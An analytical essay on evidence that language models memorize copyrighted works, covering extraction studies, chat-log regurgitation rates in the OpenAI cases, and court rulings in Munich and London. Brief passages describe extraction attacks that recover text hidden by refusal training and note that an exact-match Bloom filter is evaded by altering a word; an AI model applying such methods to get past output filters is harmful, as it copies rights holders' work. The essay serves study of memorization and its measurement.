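One output includes "Mara walked down to the harbour. Her brother was mending a net." The software ignores punctuation and finds two runs that also appear in the book, "walked down to the harbour" (five words) and "her brother was mending a net" (six words). Another output includes "He did not look up when she spoke", which adds a run of seven. Together the runs cover 18 of the book's 30 words, so the coverage score is 60%.

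A model could get this score without having seen the book. The summary already mentions the harbour, the brother, the net and his refusal to look up, and most of the rest is ordinary English. To guard against leakage, Liu and colleagues remove any part of a match that repeats five or more consecutive words of the prompt. This removes nothing here, because the summary never repeats five consecutive words of the book. If the minimum match were ten words instead of five, the score would be zero.

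A real book creates many more opportunities for chance matches. A book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, which together are about 100 times as long as the book. The software compares each output with the whole book, and a phrase that matches once counts everywhere it appears.

### Cooper's objections

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (September 2026), Cooper argues that the coverage score is an invalid measure of memorization and disputes the conclusions drawn from it. Cooper, who led several of the extraction studies described above, wrote the note after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the coverage-score paper in court. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine extraction and finds it very plausible that fine-tuning can reveal large amounts of memorized text.

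Cooper's first objection is that five words are too few. In 24 of the 243 pairs, coverage is between 20% and 51% even though no output contains a matching run of more than 20 words. For John Grisham's *The Client*, GPT-4o's coverage is 47.2% and its longest run is 20 words. After fine-tuning, none of the 243 pairs scores below 19.5%, even for books with hardly any long matches, which suggests that the score has a high floor. In the tests of Llama models that required 50-token matches, coverage of most books was below 2%. The models and prompts are different, so the comparison is rough, but it would be surprising if all three models had memorized at least a fifth of every one of these 81 books.

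The second objection is that the summaries leak some of the book's wording. They keep the original order of events and contain many of the book's own names and distinctive words, and the safeguard catches only exact runs of five or more words. The researchers' released code also includes an instruction for GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order and skip no detail, which the paper doesn't mention. This instruction makes accidental matches more likely. It also complicates comparisons between the models, because the code for Gemini and DeepSeek does not appear to include it.

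Cooper's third objection is that the researchers didn't test any books published after the models' training ended. This is probably the most important, because such a test could have answered the first two. If the same procedure gave 5% coverage on unseen books, short matches and leakage would be minor problems, but if it gave 30%, many of the reported scores would mean very little.

The paper does include another kind of control, in which the researchers fine-tuned the models on machine-written stories instead of real books and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. They concluded that expanding summaries doesn't produce high scores by itself. But GPT-4o scored 19.4% in this test, up from 6.3% before any fine-tuning, while its longest run stayed at 18 words. Cooper objects that the researchers can't treat 19.4% as near zero in a control and as a fifth of a book in the main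 results.

This objection is right, but 19.4% is not a clean false-positive rate either. The models had probably trained on *The Handmaid's Tale*, so some of the matches may be real memorization. In the same test, Gemini produced a run of 64 words and DeepSeek one of 90, which would be very hard to explain by chance. The experiment is more informative about long runs. After fine-tuning on Murakami, GPT-4o produced 551 runs of more than 20 words from Atwood's novel, the longest 425 words. After fine-tuning on the machine-written stories, it produced none. The choice of fine-tuning data clearly matters a great deal for long passages, though the experiment can't establish how many of the short matches are accidental.

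Cooper's last objection is that the paper doesn't report what the experiments cost. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost between $11,500 and $14,400, or roughly $140 to $180 per book. The paper suggests that users could extract substantial parts of a book with little effort and that the copies could replace the original. For the coverage results, this seems plainly wrong. Someone would need the book to write the summaries, and again to find the matching fragments among 100 book-lengths of other text and put them in order. Nobody would do this instead of buying a copy. The cost weakens only the paper's argument about market substitution, because it has no bearing on whether the weights encode the book.

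### The later version of the paper

A later version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, in circulation by November 2026, doesn't cite Cooper's note, and its authors don't seem to have published a separate reply. But it contains several analyses that are relevant to the objections, including some that Cooper described as missing.

One analysis breaks coverage down by the length of the matching run. Runs of five to nine words account for 76.6% of the covered text in the tests that used Murakami for fine-tuning, and 89.8% in the tests with the same author. Runs of 50 words or more account for 5.6% and 1.7%. The breakdown as a whole suggests that coverage of a typical book does come from short generic matches, although Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6% as evidence that it doesn't.

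But for a few books, the long runs are enough on their own. The table lists the pairs in which runs of 50 words or more make up the largest share of coverage.

| Book | Model | Covered by runs of 5+ words | Covered by runs of 50+ words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Twilight* | GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
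| *Sapiens* | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 24.1% |

Cooper's objection about length would not apply to the last column, because runs of 50 words are longer than the usual 50-token minimum. The publisher of *Coraline* would have good evidence that GPT-4o memorized most of the book even without the five-word score. An author whose book has 30% coverage and no long runs has almost no evidence of memorization.

The later version also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. The researchers paired each of 30 books with three unrelated books. Average coverage was 0.9% when they scored a book against the text of an unrelated book, and 11.1% when they scored it against the outputs that the fine-tuned models had generated for the unrelated book. Both are well below the main results, which averaged 35.2% with the same author and 48.5% with Murakami. The second control weakens the suggestion that generic phrases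 explain most of the coverage. But 11.1% is almost a third of 35.2%, and the true baseline is probably higher. Outputs based on another book's summaries can't borrow names and events from this book's summaries, so the control leaves out the leakage that Cooper was worried about. It also doesn't include any book that the models had never seen.

A third analysis tests for leakage directly. The average summary contains 57% of the proper nouns in its excerpt, so it reveals a lot. For 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the researchers compared the overlap between summary and excerpt with the longest match in the outputs, and found almost no correlation. This is good evidence that leakage doesn't drive the longest matches, but Cooper never claimed that it did. The researchers did not repeat the analysis for coverage, which consists mostly of much shorter matches.

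Some other evidence suggests that coverage partly reflects memorization. Books with more ratings on the website Goodreads have higher coverage, with a correlation of 0.70. Leakage alone can't easily explain this, because summaries of obscure books leak too. The researchers also point out that the three models' scores for each book have correlations of 0.90 or more. This is less persuasive, because a novel in plain, predictable prose could score highly on every model even if none had memorized it. The score seems to rise with memorization, but the researchers haven't properly measured how high it would be without any.

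### What a sound control requires

A better control would use books that came out after the models' training ended, preferably by the same writers as the older books being tested. The researchers would repeat the whole procedure on these newer books, including the fine-tuning, summaries, 100 attempts and matching. The resulting coverage would be the baseline for judging the older books' coverage.

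In their simpler test of open-weight models, Cooper and colleagues used *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the Llama models' training, as a control. They found 0% coverage apart from the copyright notice, no matter how much of the novel they supplied as a prompt. They also tested the older books on Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. This second control is harder to run for production models, because an outsider would need a comparable model that hadn't trained on the same books.

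A new book used as a control can still contain old text. When Cooper and colleagues used *Sunrise on the Reaping* as the control for *The Hunger Games*, its lines from "The Raven" got high probabilities because the model had memorized the poem. Leaving them in would have raised the threshold and made *The Hunger Games* look less memorized than it is. They removed such quotations from the control only where they could trace them to an earlier source on the web, and they left *The Hunger Games* unchanged. This is cautious, because any quotation they missed makes the final figure too low.

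The control also has to resemble the book under test. A thriller and a physics textbook differ in how predictable their sentences are, so neither is a good baseline for the other. Cooper and colleagues therefore matched *The Da Vinci Code* and three other books each with a later book by the same author. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and a little under a third of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). For *Killer Instinct*, only one passage scored higher than the control.

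One control book gives a threshold but no false-positive rate, and a different control would give a somewhat different threshold. To test how much the choice matters, the researchers raised the probability threshold 100,000-fold. The figures for *The Hunger Games* and *We Were Eight Years in Power* fell only to 46.4% and 28.4%, so the conclusion does not depend much on which control is used.

Some works can have no closely matched control. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, for example, so a tester can't compare his Sherlock Holmes stories with a new one that the model hasn't seen. The tester can use other recent mysteries or general English prose instead, but should then say so and make a more modest claim. A novel that was new to one model may also be in the training data of the next, so a plaintiff needs newer books to test each new model.

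### Completing text that was not in the training data

Even a long match might not prove that a model was trained on the text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found 50-token training passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages.

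A developer could cite this result to argue that reproducing a passage doesn't prove it was in the training data, but the figure fell to about 1% when the researchers also deleted partial matches. The model had reproduced most of the passages because the data still contained near-duplicates or shorter overlapping pieces of them. Others followed an obvious pattern, such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a small OLMo model and found that many of the memorized passages were software licences and other boilerplate. Such text exists in many slightly different versions, which remain in the data after the exact copies are deleted, so the 40% figure is probably a poor guide to novels.

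Near-duplicates don't help a defendant much, because a model that learned a chapter from an edition with different punctuation has still learned the chapter. Cooper and colleagues similarly object to treating a passage as unseen when the training data contains near-duplicates of it.

In another experiment in the 2025 paper, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues built fine-tuning datasets that did not contain a target text under the usual definition, which is based on shared runs of a given length. Some of the datasets used many overlapping fragments that were each slightly too short to count. The researchers got models fine-tuned on such data to complete six different texts word for word. This is unlikely to happen by accident, because building such a dataset requires having the target text. But a developer could train a model to reproduce a work and still truthfully report that a search of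 its training data found no copy.

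## Regurgitation rates in chat logs and in forced tests

The OpenAI litigation has produced both ChatGPT conversations and extraction tests. These are different kinds of evidence because most people who use ChatGPT aren't trying to extract memorized text.

A log-based rate is the number of copied passages found in real conversations, divided by the number of conversations searched. It is mainly evidence about market harm, because copied text can replace an article only for readers who receive it. A forced test is better evidence about whether the weights contain a copy and how much a determined user could obtain. Neither measure shows whether a particular output infringes. Even a one-in-a-million output might infringe, and OpenAI notes in its motion against the news publishers that a claim about a particular output would need a separate analysis.

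### Copied passages in real conversations

OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the articles that the publishers say OpenAI infringed, and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, or 1.2 per million conversations. In the book cases, OpenAI reports 14 verbatim or near-verbatim instances in the same 20 million conversations, or 0.7 per million. The plaintiffs' side in those cases searched 108 million conversations and found 31, or about 0.3 per million.

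The passages were short. OpenAI reports that the longest matches with news articles were 29 and 43 words. Of the 14 matches with books, 12 were 32 words or fewer, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. Most of these matches are below the usual 50-token minimum in extraction research, and showing how many are common phrases or familiar quotations would require a negative control.

OpenAI also writes that none of the 14 passages exceeded 0.017% of a book, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. A 122-word passage would be 0.017% of a book only if the book had about 718,000 words. By OpenAI's numbers, *A Game of Thrones* has about 306,000.

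As in extraction tests, a match may repeat text from the user's prompt. ChatGPT can also fetch a web page and quote from it, a feature that OpenAI calls Browse and the publishers call retrieval-augmented generation. The source hardly matters for market harm, because the reader gets the same words either way, but only text that comes from the weights is evidence of memorization. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI complains that the publishers confuse training with web browsing. The objection is fair when the question is what the model memorized, so nobody should count all 24 matches as memorization without checking where each one came from.

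Twenty-four is a small count, so chance could have made it somewhat higher or lower. If the matches were independent, a Poisson distribution gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15.4 to 35.7. Dividing by 20 million gives a rate between 0.00008% and 0.00018%. The interval would be wider if several matches came from the same user, but sampling error probably changes the rate by less than a factor of two. The larger uncertainties are about what the experts counted and which conversations they searched.

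In their joint motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) say that OpenAI has compressed tens of billions of consumer chat logs into a form that nobody can search. Even at a rate of 1.2 per million, every ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 regurgitated passages, with an interval of roughly 7,700 to 17,900. OpenAI can therefore truthfully call regurgitation extremely rare even if it has happened tens of thousands of times. However, if most of the passages were about 30 words long, few would have replaced a subscription.

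### What the percentages are percentages of

OpenAI argues that the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates, and it lists four of those rates without their denominators. The table shows how many matches each rate would imply in the 20 million conversations and in the larger set of 108 million.

| Works searched for | Reported rate | Matches implied in 20 million | Matches implied in 108 million |
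|---|---|---|---|
| The Times and Daily News | 0.00011% | 22 | 119 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 | 22 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 | 8.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 | 2.2 |

The Intercept's rate would equal 0.4 of a conversation in the 20 million sample, so it can't be a count of those conversations. A single match would have given 0.000005%. The rate fits two matches in 108 million conversations, which is 0.0000019%, or two matches in 95 million outputs, the number of separate ChatGPT responses in the 20 million conversations. The Center for Investigative Reporting's rate also doesn't correspond to a whole number of conversations in the 20 million sample, but it fits nine matches in 108 million conversations.

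The rate for The Times and the Daily News must have a different denominator. In 108 million conversations, it would mean about 119 matches, but PPC Land reports only 68 alleged regurgitations in all of the parties' opening expert reports in the news cases. In 20 million conversations, it would mean 22, close to the 24 that OpenAI's expert found. The four rates apparently use at least two denominators, so comparing them with one another, or with OpenAI's 0.00012%, is misleading. The Intercept's rate is 60 times lower than OpenAI's overall figure partly because the set searched was about five times larger, and partly because The Intercept publishes far fewer articles than all the plaintiffs together.

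The regurgitation rate also depends on whether it is calculated per conversation or per output. OpenAI introduces its book result as a search of 95 million outputs, but gets 0.00007% by dividing 14 by 20 million conversations. Dividing by outputs would give 0.000015%, nearly five times lower, so OpenAI chose the less flattering denominator. Conversations seem the better unit for estimating how many people received copied text, but a conversation can contain one response or fifty, so rates for different products or periods may not be comparable.

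A more basic problem is that most conversations have nothing to do with news or novels. People ask ChatGPT for help with code, recipes and cover letters, requests that rarely call for reciting an article. OpenAI (2025) told the court in November that the publishers conceded that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations did not relate to their claims about outputs. That leaves at most 2,000. If all 24 matches were among 2,000 relevant conversations, the rate would be 1.2%, or ten thousand times the published figure.

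That would be unfair in the other direction, since a conversation may count as relevant only because it appears to contain copied text. The most useful denominator for measuring market harm would probably be the number of conversations in which the user wanted the contents of a particular article or book. A low rate among those conversations would be strong evidence that ChatGPT doesn't substitute for the originals by copying them, while a low rate among requests for recipes is no evidence of that. Using this denominator would require classifying the requests, and the parties would presumably disagree about that too.

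### Gaps in the sample

The publishers dispute that the 20 million conversations represent ordinary use. News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations originally selected, some because it had deleted them and others because of a processing error. The two groups they describe total about 1.7 million conversations, which is closer to 9%.

This gap is too small to change the overall result by itself. If all 24 matches came from the 18 million conversations that OpenAI did not replace, and regurgitation was ten times as common in the two million that are missing, the missing conversations would have contained about 27 matches. The total would then be 51 in 20 million, or 0.00025%, which is roughly double the published rate and still very low.

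Other gaps are harder to bound. News Plaintiffs say that the replacements left too few conversations that used web retrieval, the kind most likely to quote current articles. They also say that OpenAI deleted virtually all the logs from its API, the interface it sells to software developers, and that it does not regard its enterprise customers' logs as under its control. A rate from consumer ChatGPT can't be assumed to hold for products with different users, prompts and settings. OpenAI also redacted many names and web domains in the conversations to protect privacy. A redacted name in the middle of a copied sentence splits one long match into two shorter ones, which a search may miss.

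The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat substantial regurgitation as an established fact. Granting the second request would penalize OpenAI without measuring regurgitation. News Plaintiffs offer good reasons to doubt that the published rate is exact, but missing logs can't show that the true rate was high. According to PPC Land, the publishers' September motion pressed their claims about outputs only against Microsoft, because they did not consider the issue ready for decision against OpenAI until the judge had ruled on sanctions.

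### Refusals and output filters

A log records only what ChatGPT finally showed the user. OpenAI describes four kinds of measures against regurgitation, and two of them work before or during the main training and can reduce memorization itself. It removes duplicates from the data, including passages that book reviews often quote, and it sets up training so that the model doesn't see an excerpt again until it has been through the whole dataset.

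The other two measures are applied later. OpenAI trains the finished model to recognize and refuse requests for copyrighted text. This training changes the weights, but the 2023 attack on ChatGPT and the fine-tuning experiments in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* recovered text that such training had hidden rather than removed. The last measure, an output filter, doesn't change the weights. It is software that blocks or changes a response when it matches protected text.

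Checking every response against trillions of words of training data would take too long, so OpenAI uses a data structure called a Bloom filter. It starts as a long row of zeros. For each protected sequence of words, several mathematical functions compute positions in the row, and the software changes the digits there to ones. To check a new sequence, the software computes its positions the same way. If any of them holds a zero, the sequence is definitely not in the filter. If they all hold ones, it very likely is, although other sequences may have set the same digits by coincidence.

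The filter is fast and never misses a sequence in its index, but the index covers only a fraction of the training data. OpenAI filled the index with sequences that its internal tests had found more likely to be regurgitated. A basic Bloom filter also matches only exact sequences, so changing a word gets text past it unless the software checks sequences short enough to leave out the changed word.

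Refusals and output filters can greatly lower a regurgitation rate measured from chat logs. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model would produce a memorized passage in 100 out of a million conversations if nothing stopped it. It refuses in 80 of these cases, and the filter catches 15 of the remaining 20. The log then contains five regurgitations, 95% fewer than without these measures. Someone with access to the model before refusal training, and without the filter, could still get all 100 passages.

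The filter might also make regurgitation rates for the plaintiffs' works unrepresentative of the rates for other works. The News Plaintiffs describe an internal OpenAI effort called Project Giraffe, which searched the training data for Times content and kept the passages most likely to be regurgitated. If OpenAI put these passages into the filter's index, its users would see less copied text from The Times than from a comparable newspaper that never complained. The low rates in the litigation would then be partly a result of these publishers' objections.

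Comparing conversations from before and after OpenAI introduced the filter would be a natural way to measure its effect. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before the filter. With the original 20 million, that makes 108 million logs, presumably the set in which the authors' side found 31 matches with books.

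Those numbers don't suggest that the filter made a large difference for books. If 14 of the 31 matches are the ones that OpenAI's expert found in the 20 million, the other 17 came from the 88 million older logs. That is 0.19 per million before the filter, compared with 0.7 per million in the later sample. The comparison is rough, because the two sides may have counted matches differently and ChatGPT changed in other ways. OpenAI had assembled 78 million of the older conversations by June 2023, so those involve earlier models and mostly predate web retrieval. Still, if the filter were hiding a large amount of regurgitation, we would expect to find more of it in the logs from before the filter.

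### How much the experts could force out

The publishers' experts tried much harder to extract text than ordinary users would. OpenAI says they sent more than 250 million prompts and used non-public GPT models and settings available only through the API. According to OpenAI, they obtained parts of less than 2.6% of the asserted works belonging to The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis, and extracted an average of less than 4.4% of the text of each of those works.

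But 2.6% of the archives in these tests would be between 157,000 and 281,000 articles. The five groups of publishers assert more than 10.8 million works, including 6,030,928 from The Times, according to PPC Land, so the three groups tested have between 6 million and 10.8 million. OpenAI writes "less than" 2.6%, so the actual number of articles may be a little lower.

This calculation assumes that the 2.6% refers to all the works these publishers assert, which is how OpenAI words it. OpenAI gives the number of prompts but not the number of articles the experts tested. With 250 million prompts, the experts could have tried each of the 10.8 million articles 23 times, so they could have tested them all. If they tested only some, the success rate among those was higher than 2.6%.

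The denominator also includes articles that may not have been in the training data. PPC Land reports that the publishers' own experts say only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million were. If nearly all the successful extractions came from those 6.3 million, the experts could partly extract closer to 4.5% of the articles used in training.

The average of 4.4% per work is even less informative. It comes to about 35 words of an 800-word article, but the experts could have reached it by recovering thousands of whole articles or none at all. For example, the average would be 4.4% if four in every hundred articles came out complete and the rest yielded 0.4% each. To judge whether ChatGPT can replace an article, a court needs the distribution, or at least the number of articles for which more than half the text came out.

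OpenAI's expert ran two smaller tests. In one, prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles produced more than 68,000 outputs, none of which contained regurgitation. If the outputs are independent, the true rate for such prompts is probably below 0.0044%, by the statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. That limit is 37 times the rate in the chat logs. At the rate in the logs, a test of this size would produce no regurgitation about 92% of the time, so this result adds little to what the logs show.

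The test is even less informative about how many articles a model might reproduce. The expert tried each article about 96 times, so the 68,000 attempts covered only 710 independent articles. Finding no reproduced articles among 710 is consistent with a true share of up to 0.42%, or about 45,000 of the 10.8 million works.

In the other test, the expert used more than 9,400 adversarial prompts on 19 articles, one from each of the publishers' 19 outlets, and recovered an average of 2.3% of each article's text. Nineteen articles is a very small sample for an outcome this uneven. The average would be the same if 44% of one article was recovered and nothing from the other 18.

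Oddly, OpenAI's expert seems to have extracted more text per article than the publishers' experts did. If the publishers tested all their articles, their average over the whole archive was at most 4.4% of 2.6%, or about 0.11%. OpenAI's expert got 2.3%, about 20 times as much. Luck and different rules for what counts as a match may explain some of the difference. But OpenAI's expert also sent about 495 prompts per article, while the publishers' experts, with 250 million prompts, could have averaged only about 23 across the full archive. The yield of a forced test depends on how hard the tester tries with each work, so sending fewer prompts per article may partly explain the publishers' low average.

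#### Books, and the tests in *Kadrey v. Meta*

The authors' expert focused on 212 books instead of millions of articles. The expert used more than 5.3 million prompts, almost all of which gave the model a passage from one of the books and told it to continue the passage word for word. The longest unbroken match was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*, nearly 16 times as long as the longest match in the chat logs.

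OpenAI points out that this run of 1,899 words, about six printed pages, is only 0.62% of the novel. That percentage counts a single run, not all the text the expert recovered across the prompts. The run is good evidence that the model memorized that passage, but it does not establish how much of the rest of the novel is in the weights.

The forced tests in *Kadrey v. Meta* produced much less copied text. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote in his 2025 opinion that, even with adversarial prompts, Meta's Llama models would not output more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. On that evidence, a reader could not use Llama to get the books, which helped Meta.

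Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book by one of the plaintiffs. This doesn't contradict the opinion, because their test scores the book in passages of only 50 tokens, or about 38 words. A model could reproduce much of a book in this test without ever exceeding the 50 words in the opinion. The length of the longest output matters more to someone who wants to read the book, while the total across all passages matters more for deciding whether the weights contain a copy. The 50-word limit provides little information about that total.

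### Whether only ordinary use should count

In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that courts should judge whether a use is transformative by its outputs "under realistic conditions". The brief, which supports neither side, relies on earlier cases about technologies that copy works to analyse them, such as book search and plagiarism detection. Sag argues that technical copying in those cases was fair because it did not communicate the author's original expression to a new audience, provided that it caused no significant market harm. By this reasoning, memorized text that nobody outside a laboratory receives has not reached a new audience.

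This argument is strongest for market harm. A newspaper loses nothing when its own expert uses millions of prompts to recover an article it already owns. It would also be strange if a developer's defence weakened whenever researchers invented a better attack.

The leading precedent, the Google Books case, considered deliberate extraction. Google showed short snippets of books in its search results, and the authors' experts tried to collect as much of a book as they could. OpenAI cites their result, 16%, and contrasts it with the 4.4% in the news case, so it is using a forced test as the benchmark for what fair use allows. The comparison favours OpenAI on its face, but it compares an average over a very large number of articles with the share recovered from a book. A court would need to know how much came out of the worst-affected articles.

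The publishers mainly respond that the rate of copied output should not decide the case. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they argue in their opposition that OpenAI and Microsoft copied whole articles to train models and supply answers, that this copying serves the same purpose as the original reporting, and that the defendants must prove the absence of market harm. If the judge agrees that the relevant copying took place during training, a regurgitation rate of zero would not be a complete defence.

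The authors take a similar position, but Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) also asserts that the models reproduce the authors' material to end users. Nearly all of the supporting evidence is blacked out. OpenAI says the authors have admitted that ChatGPT provides neither complete copies nor excerpts of their books. The authors also quote an OpenAI presentation as stating that the training objective made its "models want to regurgitate" their training text. That phrase describes training, so it is weak evidence about what users receive.

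A judge who accepts Sag's standard would still have to decide which conditions are realistic. Asking ChatGPT about this morning's news is ordinary use, so answers that draw on web retrieval should count, and News Plaintiffs say the sample lacks those conversations. Developers who pay for the API are also customers, and OpenAI sells them access to some of the settings it calls extreme. People who run an open-weight model such as Llama themselves have no output filter, so they can do much of what counts as a forced test of ChatGPT just by changing settings.

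## Whether a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it

An output filter can keep a memorized novel away from users, but it leaves the weights unchanged. If the weights are themselves a copy of the novel, a developer may infringe copyright just by making or distributing the model, even if no user ever sees a line of the book. The argument that they are a copy has three premises:

1. The weights encode the work.
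2. Someone can recover the work from the weights with a machine.
3. In law, a lasting object that holds a work is a copy if people can perceive the work from it, directly or with a machine.

The legal premise closely follows the US Copyright Act, whose definition of copies covers any method of fixing a work, including methods invented after Congress passed it. German courts apply a similar test, asking whether a physical object can make the work perceptible to the senses, directly or indirectly. A DVD passes both tests, even though people need a player to watch the film on it.

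In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that memorized works meet this definition. By their definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece can be reconstructed from the model. Any means of reconstruction counts, even one that an ordinary user couldn't carry out. Memorization happens during training, and in their view extracting a passage later only reveals a copy that was already there. Their argument applies only to the works a given model has memorized, since they don't claim that all learning is memorization.

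Whether a model's weights encode a work has to be tested separately for each model and each work. The evidence that Llama 3.1 70B encodes *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is about as strong as it could be, since the model recited nearly the whole book from its opening words. There is almost no evidence that the same model encodes *Sandman Slim*.

Some copyright experts reject the word "encode". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they argue that a model holds information only in atomized form and assembles a work ad hoc in response to a prompt. This may describe the mechanism fairly, but a hard drive can also store a file in scattered pieces and reassemble it on request. Whether the work's content comes from the weights or from the prompt seems more important.

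### Two rulings in Munich

On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich, LG München I, accepted the argument that a model contains a copy of a work it has memorized. GEMA, which manages rights for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued OpenAI. The case concerned GPT-4, GPT-4o and the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*.

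GEMA's evidence was ChatGPT's output. According to the law professor Förster (2026), the prompts told the chatbot that it was an expert on song lyrics and asked for the words of a particular song, which it returned exactly or almost exactly. The headnotes to the official text, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), give the two main holdings. The first is that a court can establish memorization by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt. The second is that memorized lyrics are a reproduction, because the model physically fixes them and a user can make them perceptible.

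OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them automatically. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court accepted that the exception covers copies made while preparing training data. But it did not extend the exception to training that leaves copies in the model. OpenAI's appeal was pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

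The same court went further in a second GEMA case, against the music generator Suno. This time GEMA claimed the music of six songs but not the lyrics. According to Munich Regional Court I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in a song's lyrics, its title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno returned recordings in which the judges clearly recognized the originals. Nobody disputed that Suno had trained on the six songs. The court reasoned that the tunes must have come from the model, because the same words can fit many different tunes. It also cited experiments by Roh and colleagues, who typed in nonsense that imitated the sound of a song's lyrics and got back music close to the original.

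GEMA sent its prompt for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" 176 times and its prompt for "Big in Japan" 124 times, without changing either, and submitted one output for each song. Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the result. The court replied that repeating a prompt doesn't steer a model, because the input, the weights and therefore the probabilities stay the same.

This is correct about each output on its own. But GEMA chose the outputs that showed the infringement most clearly, and the closest of 176 attempts will resemble the original more than a typical attempt, even if the model has memorized nothing. A negative control would show how much this selection matters. A tester could make 176 attempts with the lyrics of a song written after the model was trained, and have the same judges compare the closest one with the real tune. Still, chance seems unlikely to produce the whole melody of a hit,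 and Suno never suggested that it had.

#### Suno's objections

Suno argued that its model's parameters could not hold even 1% of its training data, according to the analysis by Conventus Law. The court called this irrelevant because GEMA claimed only that six songs were in the model. Some arithmetic supports the court, since a model too small to store all its training data could still memorize a particular work. A 300-page novel takes up about half a megabyte as plain text, which is about one part in 280,000 of the 140 gigabytes taken up by the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes each.

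Suno also argued that a copy needs a stable storage location and a precisely identifiable form. Its legal expert relied on decisions of the EU Court of Justice. The Munich judges traced the requirement of precision to a case in which that court denied copyright to the taste of a spreadable cheese because nobody can identify a taste precisely enough. They replied that the requirement applies to the work, not to the copy. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards sounds that people can't hear, and to a type of JPEG that scatters a picture's information throughout the file, both of which are legally copies.

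In the Suno case, the court also did not require an exact match, only that the weights take over part of the work's content and not merely patterns. In the OpenAI case, the court had described the lyrics as taken over "completely", but audio models are designed to discard fine detail.

The court held that a model can contain a copy of a work even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters, although the court cited a legal commentary that disagrees. Under this reasoning, a developer can't avoid the claim that its model contains a copy by filtering outputs. The difficulty of extracting works didn't affect whether Suno's model contained copies, but it did affect which right Suno infringed. The right of making available to the public requires that people can get a work at a time they choose, and GEMA's claim under that right failed because it had taken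 up to 176 identical prompts to produce a match. GEMA won instead under a broader right of communication to the public.

The judgment is not final. Critics of the earlier ruling object that a model is supposed to learn patterns and memorizes only by accident. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that treating this by-product as an infringing reproduction stretches the term far beyond its purpose. This is a reasonable argument about whether the mining exception should cover memorization, but a weaker argument that no copy exists, because people can make copies without meaning to.

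### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

On 4 November 2025, a week before the first Munich ruling, a London court reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith (2025) rejected the photo agency's claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of its pictures.

By then, Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the copying took place in the UK (Farmaki, 2025). It had also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts that produced them. The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an infringing copy that someone made elsewhere. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Adde (2026) reports that Getty argued the weights were such a copy because Stability AI would have infringed its copyright by making them in the UK.

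An infringing copy must be an "article", and the judge agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Getty lost because she rejected its claim that the weights encode the works. She wrote that training on Getty's pictures had altered the weights, but that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025).

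Getty had little evidence to the contrary. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Major win for Stability AI in UK* reports that the judge called her findings "extremely limited", partly because Getty's examples came from its own tests of early versions and not from real users. Some outputs reproduced Getty's watermark, which won Getty a narrow trademark claim. But the watermark appears on a huge number of pictures, so a model can learn it without memorizing any of the photographs underneath.

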